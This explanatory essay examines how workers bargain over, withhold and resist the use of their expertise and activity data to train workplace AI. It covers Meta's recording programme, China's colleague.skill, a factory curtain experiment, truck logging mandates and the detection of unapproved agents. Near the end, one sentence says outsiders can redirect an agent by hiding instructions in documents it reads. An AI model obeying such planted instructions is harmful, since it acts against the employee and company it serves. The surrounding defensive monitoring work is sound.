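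Under collective ownership, the workers bargain together, and if talks fail the firm has neither workers nor records. One worker's contribution therefore cannot weaken a colleague's bargaining position. Compared with having no AI, the workers as a group gain only if the AI outperforms the least productive of them, so the wage stays at 5 when the AI can produce only 4.

*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine possible policies. MIT News reports that Danielle Li, who co-developed the model, has called in the *Financial Times* for clearer rights over work data and payment for it. The model implies that such rights would be worth more to people in common jobs if they could exercise them jointly rather than individually.

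### Other employers and other people's data

The model has only one firm, so it understates some workers' bargaining power. If a rival would pay the worker in the example 4.50, her employer could not keep her for 3. Competition between employers should therefore help here, as it does with the ratchet effect, at least for workers whose skills are useful elsewhere.

But modeling only one firm may also make collective ownership look stronger than it is. The union's power comes from being able to leave the firm without any usable data. If the firm can buy an AI that was trained on another company's staff and produces 3, its fallback is 3 whatever its own workers decide, and their wage would be 3.50 instead of 5. A union in one company could do little to prevent this.

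*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes bargaining on a larger scale. People who produce information, such as researchers, journalists and creative workers, would form ventures across an industry or sector. Trusted intermediaries would negotiate with AI companies over how they use data, what they report and what they pay. Bargaining at this scale would deal better with outside data, but it would require agreement among people who work for competing employers and may never have met.

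### Disagreements inside a union

Cullen and colleagues treat the union as a single bargainer that cares only about its members' total pay, but they acknowledge that differences in skill could cause serious friction. Suppose one member produces 16 and another 4, and the union wins half of the total of 20. An equal split gives each member 5. Without AI, the expert would have earned 8 and the novice 2 by bargaining alone, so the expert has reason to make a separate deal.

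Paying members for what they contributed would keep the expert happier, but someone would have to measure each contribution. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that a company can often identify who wrote a particular prompt or example if it recorded the author at the time. After a model has been trained on that material, its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) don't store each contribution separately, so the company can only roughly estimate one person's influence.

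Individual ownership assumes that a worker can take her data with her, but current methods for making a model forget particular data are hard to verify and can damage its other abilities. A company can delete an entire add-on module trained on its staff's work, but it cannot remove one worker's share from the module. A threat to withdraw everyone's records is therefore more practical than one worker's threat to withdraw hers, though neither withdrawal would remove what a later model had already learned from the first one.

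In the model, contributing knowledge also takes no effort, whereas explaining a method properly can take hours. Under an equal split, a member of a large union would do that work herself and receive a small fraction of the benefit.

### Workers who cannot hide their methods

Some workers have little choice about what they reveal. The 2025 draft cites an OECD survey in which three-quarters of US firms said they used monitoring tools to collect data on their workers, and 90 per cent of those firms did not let workers opt out. For example, a call-centre worker who must use a recorded line can withhold expertise only by handling the call badly.

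Ekelhart and colleagues point to a similar difficulty with AI assistants. An assistant becomes useful as a worker corrects it and gives it examples, so withholding expertise may mean giving up the tools she works with. In the model, workers who would lose that much by hiding their expertise would share it fully. Firm-owned AI would then reduce their later wages without the loss of output that can make a firm regret owning the AI. An employer may therefore have less reason to offer a fairer arrangement when workers are less able to resist.

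However, participants in the study believed they had plenty of room to hold back. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, they thought they could control what employers saw by choosing how carefully to document their work, or by talking on unmonitored channels.

### Survey-takers and employees

A survey answer is very different from knowledge built up over years in a job. Prolific participants don't risk being passed over for promotion if they refuse to sell their data, and most have another source of income. An employee risks more, whether she shares her knowledge or withholds it. The sample in the 2025 draft was also unusual, since 72 per cent managed other people and 34 per cent were unionised.

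*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to real job knowledge. The researchers paid 61 people US$10 an hour to take part, all of whom worked full-time in management, sales, marketing or human resources, and gave each a realistic task from their field. A salesperson, for example, had to deal with a customer who wanted a larger discount than the salesperson could approve. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, and discussed it with two simulated colleagues. A language model turned this material into a draft "skill", a set of reusable instructions, which the participants could correct.

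They then decided whether to let an organisation reuse the material. 30 of 31 participants agreed when the users would be human professionals, compared with 23 of 30 when the users would be AI systems. The difference was statistically significant, but would not have been if one of the seven who refused AI had agreed. Participants made broadly similar choices about a repository they believed was real.

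Song and colleagues also found that participants who considered AI reuse expected to lose more control and more of the influence that came with their expertise. This supports the idea that people treat AI differently from a colleague who wants to learn. But the employer was imaginary, and the study does not show how many employees would refuse a request from their own manager. It also compared two kinds of user, whereas Cullen and colleagues compared people with and without a warning.

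### Agent logs that become training data

If a company logs an employee's corrections to her weekly-report agent, it could use the log to train a model for next year's agent. Ekelhart and colleagues note that a rule to delete logs after 90 days does little if the company trained a model on them in the second week.

If she is the only person who knows how to prepare the report, her corrections could make it noticeably easier for her employer to do without her, so she has good reason to make them on a private account. If ten colleagues prepare similar reports, withholding her own corrections protects her very little. Either way, the log the company uses to monitor the deployed agent may be the same one it could use to train her replacement. A company that wants her to correct the agent where others can see it could keep the monitoring logs out of training, or agree terms with the whole team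 before collecting them.

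## Refusal and sabotage of workplace AI

In the experiments on withholding expertise, people turned down requests from researchers or imaginary employers. In spring 2026, real employers were making similar requests. Companies in China asked staff to write up their working methods as instructions for AI agents, and Meta began recording its American employees' computer use to train agents. Some Chinese workers responded with software that makes a write-up look complete while leaving out the important details. At Meta, the best-documented resistance was open, with hostile questions on internal forums and a petition.

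When employees openly refuse to write up their work, the employer knows what it hasn't received and can plan around it. A write-up with little substance is a bigger problem, because the employer may build an agent on it and learn what is missing only when the agent fails.

### Colleague.skill and the reply to it

Caixin's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes employers asking workers to turn their experience and intuition into prompts and workflows so the work can continue after they leave. Xu Kejia, a Stanford student, took an internship at a Chinese technology company to write animation scripts, but her real task turned out to be teaching an AI system to write with a human feel. This often took longer than writing the script herself.

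In late March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, released colleague.skill, a free program that any manager could download. It turns a person's records from workplace apps such as Feishu and DingTalk into an agent that can write weekly reports, carry out routine workflows and review code. Many people took it as satire of companies that would rather keep a copy of an employee than the employee. But Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports that Zhou aimed to preserve the team's knowledge and was uncomfortable when users began talking of "refining colleagues".

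Within a week another developer had published a reply, anti-distillation.skill. "Distillation" here means extracting a person's know-how into an AI system. An employee whose manager has asked for a write-up can run it through the tool, which replaces her most useful insights with what Caixin calls "correct but useless nonsense" and saves the original for her privately. A milder program, keep-a-hand.skill, helps a worker identify the skills that would be hardest to replace, such as critical judgement, so that she can keep those to herself and hand over standard procedures.

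Suppose the employee who writes the weekly report knows that one branch always sends its sales figures late, and that she has to estimate them from the month before. She might write hollow instructions that just tell the agent to make sure the data is complete. That instruction would be correct, and a manager who has never written the report would probably not notice that anything was missing. He would be more likely to find the gap if he ran the agent on past weeks and compared the results with her reports.

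The reply tool is also limited because it changes only the documents that an employee hands in, while colleague.skill can learn from messages already stored in the company's apps. If she once explained the late figures to a colleague in a chat, leaving them out of her write-up may protect very little.

### Online attention and real use

Colleague.skill collected nearly 15,000 stars within days on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A star is more like a bookmark than a sign that somebody has used the program. The reply attracted more than 4 million views, which likewise shows that people found the idea interesting or funny. Nobody has published a count of workers who gave their employers a hollow write-up, and one would be hard to make because the method works only when the employer doesn't notice.

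The evidence that some employers build copies of their staff is firmer. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a gaming media company in Shandong province where an employee resigned and left behind an AI model trained on his working habits and conversations. It introduced itself to his former colleagues as his "digital avatar" and invited questions at any time. A software engineer at a cloud provider in Seattle told Caixin about a more ordinary practice, in which a team put its shared experience into skills for reviewing code.

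These are individual cases, and a model that answers questions about old projects is far from a replacement for the person who ran them. The World of Chinese (2026) reports that some people think the threat from colleague.skill is overblown. The episode is good evidence that many Chinese workers recognised the fear behind the joke, but it can't show how many acted on it.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

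One engineer at Meta had already guessed that the company wanted employees' AI use as training data. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would collect much broader data through its Model Capability Initiative. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the program would record US-based employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of their screens.

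Meta said it wanted the recordings because its models struggled with simple computer tasks, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the models needed real examples, and that Meta would use the recordings only for training and not to assess employees' performance. An internal memo told employees they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

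Any employee's clicks would teach an agent to use a dropdown menu about equally well, because the task takes no expertise. But in a separate memo, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a more ambitious goal. Agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them, and the agents would learn from the moments when an employee felt the need to step in. These corrections reveal much more of a person's judgement than mouse movements do, and an employee who read both memos had reason to think that the company would eventually want hers too.

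The announcement also came in the same week that Meta confirmed it would lay off 10 per cent of its workforce, about 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes from the internal discussion that followed. Employees asked how the company would keep their health and financial information out of the recordings, since the software could monitor their use of Gmail. Bosworth suggested not checking personal email on a work computer. When someone asked how to opt out, he answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop".

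Employees in Europe were exempt because of privacy law and worker protections. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on the surveillance of workers, and that state laws at most require employers to disclose it.

Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to scrap the programme. That is a little over 2 per cent of the workforce, if 8,000 people were 10 per cent of it, though the share among the Americans whom Meta was recording must have been higher. As well as objecting to being replaced by AI, they worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some complained that it drained their batteries.

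In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*, ask to leave the programme. The petition's organisers said this was not enough.

A security failure then led Meta to pause the programme, which the petition had not done. On 18 June, someone at Meta discovered that staff across the company could open the databases of recordings, and the first repair did not work (Outlook Business, *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*). An engineer posted an internal security notice the following Monday, and angry comments filled the company's forums before Meta paused the programme. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no indication that any employee had improperly looked at the data (*Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal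 Data Leak*). Business Standard reports that the exposed material included private conversations.

The programme was still suspended in September. Meta said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned, but had not said whether it had trained any models on the data it had already collected. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that the underlying problem does not end when the monitoring stops.

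A lawsuit has also raised doubts about Meta's assurance about how it would use the data. The Irish Times' *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs* (2026) reports on the case, filed in California, which alleges that the company used AI tools and data from monitoring keystrokes and activity to choose whom to lay off. No court has upheld the allegation, but it shows why a promise about the use of recordings is hard to rely on, because employees can't see what happens to the recordings after the company has them.

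It is hard to say how much the employees' resistance achieved. The petition probably helped win the pauses and exemptions, and anger on the forums may have made it harder for Meta to repair the database quietly and continue. But Meta kept recording through two months of protest and stopped only after the leak.

### Who shares willingly

Meta at first allowed no exceptions, and the Chinese workers who wanted to refuse were replying to their own managers. People may respond differently when they have a choice. Most of the professionals whom Song and colleagues asked to share their expertise with AI systems agreed.

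In their written explanations, eight of the 30 people in this group mentioned that sharing could benefit others, and five of those eight thought this applied to sharing through AI. One participant found AI extremely useful at work because it drew on information that other people had contributed, and was happy to contribute in return. Participants who were sharing with human professionals mentioned benefits to others more often (16 of 31). One of them, a negotiator, saw "no reason to gatekeep my sales tactics".

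Of the 23 participants who agreed to AI reuse, 87 per cent released their solution to the problem and 87 per cent their reasoning, but only 65 per cent released their conversations with colleagues. The difference was not statistically significant, but participants gave sensible reasons for withholding conversations, which can contain private feedback about employees and remarks that could mislead someone who doesn't know the circumstances.

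Participants also rated what would make them more willing to share, on a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much more willing. Receiving credit averaged 6.07 among those asked to share with AI and 4.97 among those asked to share with people. Being able to review, correct, restrict or withdraw a contribution averaged 6.03 and 5.26, respectively. Some participants preferred to stay anonymous, so giving credit does not have to involve naming the contributor.

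Five of the 30 raised concern about replacement in their own words, compared with one of the 31 who were sharing with people. The concern was less common than the Chinese jokes might suggest, but an employee at Meta who had just read about 8,000 layoffs might have answered differently.

### What surveys mean by sabotage

Two surveys seem to show that resistance to AI is widespread. Writer, which sells AI software to companies, found that 29 per cent of workers admitted to sabotage. Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, found that 47 per cent of 11,838 workers were resisting AI. That doesn't make the numbers false, but both firms have a reason to prefer broad definitions and striking words, because executives alarmed by the results may become customers.

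Some definitions of AI sabotage include using a tool the employer hasn't approved. An employee who pastes her sales figures into a better assistant than the company's own may create a serious security risk, but she isn't trying to make AI fail and could be the most enthusiastic AI user in her department.

"Resisting" is an even broader term. If Gartner's sample were random, it would be large enough to put the 47 per cent within about one percentage point of the true figure, but the meaning of the word would still be unclear. An employee who tells her manager that she thinks a tool gives poor answers is resisting it, and she may be right about the tool.

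It helps to sort the behaviour by what the employee intends and what the employer can see:

| What an employee does | Can the employer see it? | Is it deliberate damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a petition against recording | Yes | No |
| Declines to use the company's assistant | Often, from usage records | No |
| Uses an unapproved assistant | Often not | No, though it may expose data |
| Hands in a hollow write-up | Rarely | Arguably, if she expects an agent to rely on it |
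| Gives an agent false information so that it fails | Rarely | Yes |

Only the last row is clearly sabotage in the ordinary sense. The hollow write-up is harder to judge. The employee who wrote it has kept something to herself, like the machinists who worked slowly while the company timed a new job, but she has also led her employer to believe that the instructions are complete. It is similarly hard to say whether the General Electric operators who let a bad tape run were committing sabotage.

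The 29 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of workers who admitted to deliberate damage. Suppose, for illustration, that of every 29 people who said yes, 15 had only used an unapproved tool and 9 had only avoided the company's assistant. Deliberate damage would then come to 5 per cent of workers. The true figure could be lower or a good deal higher, and some people who have damaged a system won't admit it in a survey. Probably well below three in ten workers deliberately damage their employers' AI, but the headline figures don't support a more exact estimate.

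### Refusing in the open

Workers have less reason to obstruct AI in secret if they can object openly without losing their jobs. In China, courts have sided with some workers displaced by AI. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a graphic designer in Guangzhou, surnamed Wei, whose employer dismissed him after AI took over his work. The company paid him 41,000 yuan, about $6,000, and argued that circumstances had changed. The court found the dismissal illegal and ordered the company to pay another 35,000 yuan. In Hangzhou, according to Caixin, a court awarded 261,000 yuan in a case involving a 40 per cent pay cut and a dismissal over AI.

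These rulings make it more expensive to replace a worker, but they don't stop an employer from copying her methods first. Chen Tianhao, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, told The World of Chinese that the tacit knowledge workers develop on the job should in principle belong to them, and that contracts should define who may use it. According to Caixin, the biggest practical obstacle for a worker who goes to court is proving that a company trained a model on her data in particular.

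Unions can settle some disputes over workplace AI in advance. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America reached an agreement with the Hollywood studios that ran until May 2026. Under it, studios could not require writers to use AI software, though writers could choose to use it if the studio consented. Studios had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI, and they could not treat AI-generated text as source material, a practice that might have reduced a writer's credit or pay. Because writers could openly refuse to use AI, they had no need to pretend to use a tool they disliked.

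The two sides did not agree on whether studios could use writers' work to train AI, even though the guild had stopped much of Hollywood's production for five months. The guild only reserved its right to argue that studios could not. AI training was also the issue that mattered most to Meta's employees.

Another agreement, from December 2023, covers video-game testers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns. The company promised to notify their union, part of the Communications Workers of America, when its use of AI might affect members' work, and to bargain over the effects if the union asked. This right is much weaker than a veto, but the testers should hear about a recording programme before it is installed on their computers. Meta's employees had to argue about theirs afterwards.

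European employees often have more bargaining power. Where German employees have elected a works council to represent them, their employer generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The council can therefore bargain over what the system records, how long the company keeps the records and whether it may use them in dismissal decisions.

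An agreement on training data would also have to be technically feasible. Besides recording who contributed what, Ekelhart and colleagues suggest keeping workers' own prompts, examples and lessons in a separate store, which the worker could control alone or jointly, while client files stay with the company. The parties would agree beforehand what happens to each kind of material when someone leaves. The employee with the weekly report could then take her general method for checking figures to her next job and leave behind the sales data and the note about the late branch. A union would need to negotiate this before the company trains its model.

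## Closer monitoring on a phone assembly line and in trucks

A works council can bargain over what a monitoring system records, but both the council and the employer may be unsure how closer monitoring will affect the work. In a Chinese phone factory, output rose after a researcher screened off some assembly lines with curtains. In American trucking, drivers obeyed the legal limits on their hours much more often once a device recorded those hours automatically, but crashes did not clearly fall.

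### Faster methods that managers never saw

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a factory in southern China whose 14,000 workers could make up to two million mobile devices a week. Its managers, who wanted to see everything, could look across the whole floor, tell a person's job and rank from the colour of their hat, and read each line's hourly output on a whiteboard.

Bernstein would have stood out on the assembly line, so three Chinese-born students took jobs there as ordinary operators and lived in the factory's dormitories. Only three senior managers knew who they were. During breaks, the students went to an office on another floor to record what they had noticed.

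Workmates soon taught the students quicker ways to do their jobs, and told them to stop using these whenever a manager or customer was in sight. One student had to fit covers with barcode stickers onto circuit boards. The official method was to fit the covers and then take every board out of its rack again to scan it. Her trainer scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, so each board came out only once. The student thought this made applying the stickers at least four times as fast. When a supervisor who had corrected them was nearby, they went back to the official method.

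Roy's workmates kept secrets because they feared a cut in their piece rates, but these workers had other reasons. The phone factory paid operators a flat rate per shift, and a line that beat its quota stood idle until the shift ended. The suggestion boxes stayed empty. Operators said explaining a better method took time and could get them into trouble. A training coordinator who had started as an operator said managers would ask how much an idea was worth, and workers didn't have the data to answer.

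They also hid the line's need for extra workers. One student counted 17 people at 13 stations that were supposed to have one operator each. An operator explained that when managers raised the hourly target, engineers and line leaders helped the line reach it and then left, so the line needed extra people to keep up. When important visitors came, a supervisor sent the extra people to a rest area, so the visitors would have seen a line that appeared to meet its target with fewer workers than it used.

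The whiteboard was no more reliable. At 9:56, a student saw a worker write down 240 units for the hour from nine to ten without checking the computer's count. The Hawthorne wiremen had evened out their figures too, but managers on this line had a computer record of the real output.

### Curtains round two lines

Bernstein returned ten months later with two other students, planning to test the effect of making work more visible. While engineers were hanging a curtain between two lines, an operator said people would be much more productive if curtains closed off the whole line, so Bernstein decided to test her idea instead.

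He randomly chose two of the 16 lines that made data cards for computers and had them curtained off. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains and 28 did not. The experiment lasted five months. Managers could still walk in and follow each line's output on the computer system.

| Defect-free units per hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews behind curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
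| Other crews | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

Subtracting the second change from the first gives an effect of 24.9 units an hour, or about 11.5 per cent of the curtained crews' earlier output. Bernstein puts the gain at 10 to 15 per cent. His calculations that allow for lasting differences between lines give a smaller gain of 14.5 to 16.7 units, or about 7 to 8 per cent. A stricter test, which reduces the daily figures to one average before the curtains and one after, gives 21 units, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 40. The curtains probably raised output, but four crews are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

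The Hawthorne effect is an unlikely explanation, because the night crews believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. Crews swapped shifts about once a month, so Bernstein also tracked each group through the changes. Those who had started on nights gained about 25 units an hour, and those who had started on days gained about 23.

### What the crews did behind the curtains

Operators attributed the gain about equally to solving small problems themselves, trying out new ideas and having fewer interruptions. Solving problems themselves had been risky when others could see them, because anyone who saw them depart from the official method would blame the departure for the problem they were trying to fix. One student had watched her line wait two hours for an engineer with the authority to approve a repair. Behind the curtain, workers moved to a neighbouring station when it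 fell behind and learned one another's jobs when the line was quiet.

They also had the testing software's messages translated. The software was in English, which most operators could not read, so they had to stop and call an engineer whenever a red message appeared, even when it only meant that they should try again. On the first day behind the curtain, a junior supervisor asked everyone to copy down the messages they didn't understand. He got an engineering manager to translate them and posted the translations beside the computer.

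The students listed 16 new ways of working that operators tried in the first week. Some were old ideas that people had been waiting to test. A trial can slow a line before it raises output, and middle managers had little reason to accept that risk. Workers also no longer needed to post lookouts or switch to slower methods when somebody walked past, and fewer people stopped to chat or play with the parts.

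The crews moved their whiteboards outside the curtain and kept writing smoothed figures on them. Inside, they put the real count on computer screens so that everyone could see whether the line was on target. They still wanted an accurate count for their own use.

The operators' improvements stayed secret for only about a month, until the company's analysts noticed the higher output and many people went behind the curtains to find out what had changed. By then the operators had results to show, which made a new method easier to defend. Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014) describes Bernstein's finding that other organisations had deliberately set up "zones of privacy".

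Bernstein measured output per line, not per worker, so extra people behind a curtain could also have raised output. He could not take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because the busy season arrived and the factory then changed its products. The experiment also cannot separate the three explanations that operators gave, or show that curtains would work at a company with a different pay system. Roy's workmates already had a quota to protect, and might have used a curtain to rest.

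### Truckers and the electronic log

According to *'Data Driven' Review*, a review of a book by the sociologist Karen Levy, federal rules have limited the hours of interstate truck drivers in the US since 1937, and drivers, employers and customers have got round them ever since. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logs, which they could easily falsify. On 18 December 2017 the government began requiring nearly all drivers to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the truck's engine, but it kept the same limits on hours.

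The federal government required monitoring devices in trucks to prevent accidents caused by tired drivers. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

Levy argues in *Data Driven* that exact timekeeping made the rules more rigid. She spent years interviewing drivers at truck stops and meeting managers and regulators. Most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile and earn nothing for time spent loading, unloading or refuelling. Some therefore had a strong reason to drive longer than the law allowed. The device removed an easy way to do so but didn't change how they were paid.

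A driver can make up some of the loss by going faster. Suppose she earns 60 cents a mile and used to drive 12 hours, one more than the legal limit, at an average of 50 miles an hour. If the device makes her stop at 11 hours, she loses 50 miles and $30. To cover the same 600 miles in 11 hours, she has to average about 54.5 miles an hour. Her hours now comply with the law, but she may be speeding or following other vehicles too closely.

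Levy's essay on the mandate, *Labor Under Many Eyes*, describes how companies that had to buy the devices also use them to track speed, fuel use and routes, often as part of a larger management system. Jotwell recounts an exchange from her book in which managers repeatedly messaged a sleeping driver over 90 minutes. One message read, "Why aren't you rolling? You have hours". When the driver replied that there was a bad storm, they answered that the Weather Channel showed only a small shower. Managers could see from the record how many legal hours he had left, but not whether he was rested or the road was safe.

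Managers did not always want drivers to obey the rules, either. In Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022), Levy says companies accepted or even encouraged drivers' resistance more often than she expected, because they also wanted goods to arrive quickly. She found that experienced drivers objected most to the devices, and that some left the industry. If the drivers who left were safer than their replacements, the devices could have made the roads more dangerous without anyone driving faster.

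### Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving

*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) measured what happened after the mandate, using records of four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to the start of September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the study used eight of them as a comparison group for the smaller carriers that the mandate affected most.

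Carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations after the mandate, but 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and frequent lane changes. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large ones, and may have risen. Scott and colleagues call the shift to unsafe driving "offense displacement", a criminology term for breaking a different rule when people can no longer break the first without being caught.

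The researchers had published simpler before-and-after figures in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, which show how much the pattern varied with the size of the carrier:

| Change from 2017 to 2018 | Independent owner-operators | Two to six trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-driving violations per week | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Crashes per week | +11.6% | Similar rise | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

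Before the mandate, inspectors found intentional hours violations in 10.6 per cent of inspections of owner-operators. The share fell to 8.0 per cent at first, and to 6.0 per cent after April 2018, when the government increased the penalties for driving without a device. Large carriers already had very few such violations.

Small carriers were also less able to adjust. A large company can leave spare trailers at a customer's site, so its driver can drop one off, pick up another and leave. A small carrier's driver often has to wait while the customer loads or unloads the truck, which leaves less time to drive.

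Small carriers may have had more crashes because they carried more freight in 2018. The researchers allowed for this with an index of total shipments and data on registered carriers, and still found no improvement in safety. But these are indirect measures of how far each group drove, and the data cover less than nine months after the mandate began. The evidence that the devices failed to reduce crashes in that period is stronger than the evidence that they caused more.

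FreightWaves' later article *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the US government can't confirm whether the mandate has improved safety, and that studies suggest it has not. In another, *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*, the American Trucking Associations, which represents large carriers, defends the mandate by pointing out that hours violations fell by more than half. A group representing owner-operators disputes that it made the roads safer. Both could be right, since violations could fall without the roads becoming safer.

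Some companies also seem to have learned to falsify the new records. In FreightWaves' *ELD loopholes fueling fraud, driving good carriers out of business, experts warn*, the president of one trucking company says that fleets with manipulated devices run up to 5,000 miles a week, twice as far as fleets that obey the rules. At 60 miles an hour, a driver would need about 83 hours to cover 5,000 miles. The president competes with these fleets and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but manufacturers do certify their own devices.

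### When monitoring works

Monitoring can also make people work better. Bernstein cites a careful study by Mas and Moretti (2009), which found that supermarket checkout workers became more productive when faster colleagues could see them. According to the University of Arkansas, many studies have found that electronic monitoring reduces absenteeism, shirking and fraud, sometimes with benefits beyond the behaviour it records.

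The result of monitoring seems to depend partly on how closely the measure tracks the goal. A checkout worker who serves customers faster is doing much of what the shop wants, as long as she doesn't make more mistakes. In the phone factory, the number of defect-free units was a better measure of what the company wanted than whether operators followed the official method, which was not a good one. Legal driving hours are a weaker guide to safety than they appear, because research has linked fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

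The effect of monitoring also depends on who is watching. The checkout workers sped up in front of colleagues who did the same job. Behind the curtains, operators worked more openly in front of one another than before, and they used what they saw to help. A manager who rarely did the job might see only that somebody had left her station. Still, workers shouldn't always be free to hide what they do. The operators' shortcuts mostly produced more data cards, but a trucker who hides a 16-hour day puts other people in danger.

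Workers will also respond to how they expect the record to be used. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, describes a worker who learned from colleagues who had been disciplined that he had to keep his productivity score at 85 per cent or risk removal from his project. He still didn't know how the company calculated the score, so he had reason to worry about it but could learn little from it about doing the job better. The crews behind the curtains, by contrast, used their own count to see when they were falling behind.

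Punishment can still be an effective way to enforce a particular rule, as the fall in hours violations after April 2018 suggests. But it also gives people a reason to hide mistakes and useful experiments, as well as misconduct. An employer takes the same risk if it uses an AI agent's logs to discipline the employee who runs the agent.

No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and a phone factory differs from a trucking company in many other ways. Levy thinks the underlying problem for truckers is pay. If companies paid drivers for hours spent waiting as well as for miles driven, drivers would lose less by stopping when tired and would have less reason to speed to make up time.

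## Overseeing AI agents through the employees who use them

A truck's electronic log records driving hours whether or not the driver likes it, but monitoring an AI agent depends much more on the employee using it. The employee often chooses the agent, writes its instructions, approves its actions and decides whether to report problems. If she does any of these badly, the company's records may still look normal.

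| What the employee does | What she may gain by doing it badly | What the monitor then sees |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the agent | A better tool, hidden free hours, or corrections her employer can't use for training | No activity, or someone who seems not to use AI |
| Writes its instructions | Less time spent explaining, and methods only she knows | An agent that did what it was told |
| Approves its actions | A task finished sooner | Her approval beside every action |
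| Reports its faults | No blame, and no questions about how she works | A clean record |

Most of the evidence comes from software developers, who were the first to use agents widely. It points to haste and habit more often than deceit.

### Finding unapproved agents

An employee who pastes sales figures into an unapproved chatbot exposes those figures, but the chatbot can't access anything else on her computer. An agent usually runs with her access rights, so it can open her files, send messages in her name and change whatever she is allowed to change. Somebody outside the company can also redirect the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document it reads. The company's systems may record whatever the agent does as her activity.

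Agents can also leave behind scripts and automations that nobody approved. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, model how these could accumulate. Let *X* be the number of unapproved tools in a company this month. The company removes a share δ of them each month, or people abandon them. Employees using agents create *n* new ones, and the existing tools create a further *r* each without human help. Next month's number is

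(1 − δ + *r*)*X* + *n*.

The total levels off if δ is larger than *r* and grows exponentially if it is smaller. In one illustration, each employee creates half a tool a month and *r* is 0.10. If the company removes 15 per cent of the tools each month, the total settles at 10 per employee, but if it removes only 5 per cent, the total never stops growing. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how fast such tools reproduce, so the model shows what a company would need to find out but doesn't predict that the total will grow exponentially.

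A company has to find a tool before it can deliberately remove it. Canale and Soulis sort the agents on company computers into nine classes. Some are commercial products, such as coding agents, desktop agents and AI-based browsers. Others are home-made scripts with no product name or installer, which are the hardest to identify. The classes also cover AI models that run on the computer and the supporting software that agents use. Six kinds of evidence can reveal an agent: the program's identity, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and traces of past use.

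Behaviour alone is a poor guide, because an agent that contacts an online service and runs commands behaves much like an ordinary automation script. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically and differ only in the service they contact. A rule that looks only at behaviour must flag both or neither. Their own program, Agent Detector, therefore also checks whether the service provides an AI model. They tested it on one Windows laptop against three simpler methods, using 12 artificial agents and 9 ordinary programs:

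| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behaviour rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behaviour rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score overstates the program's accuracy. An agent counted as found if the program caught it in at least three of five runs, and two agents were caught in exactly three. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after seeing its mistakes on some of the same cases. There were no false alarms among the nine ordinary programs, but with so small a sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate still extends to about a third. In a repeat of the test with administrator rights, the program found 11 of the 12 agents.

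Agent Detector normally scans once an hour, so it can miss an agent that works on and off. In a separate trial, such an agent showed up in only 15 of 40 scans made at random moments. The program also misses agents that don't run on the laptop and some whose connections it can't link to an AI service. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an employee has no unapproved agent.

When the program finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice with the company's policy instead of blocking the agent. She must acknowledge the notice, which returns at every scan that still detects the agent. Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know the policy, and that blocking would push some of them towards tools that are even harder for the company to see.

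### Instructions that leave too much out

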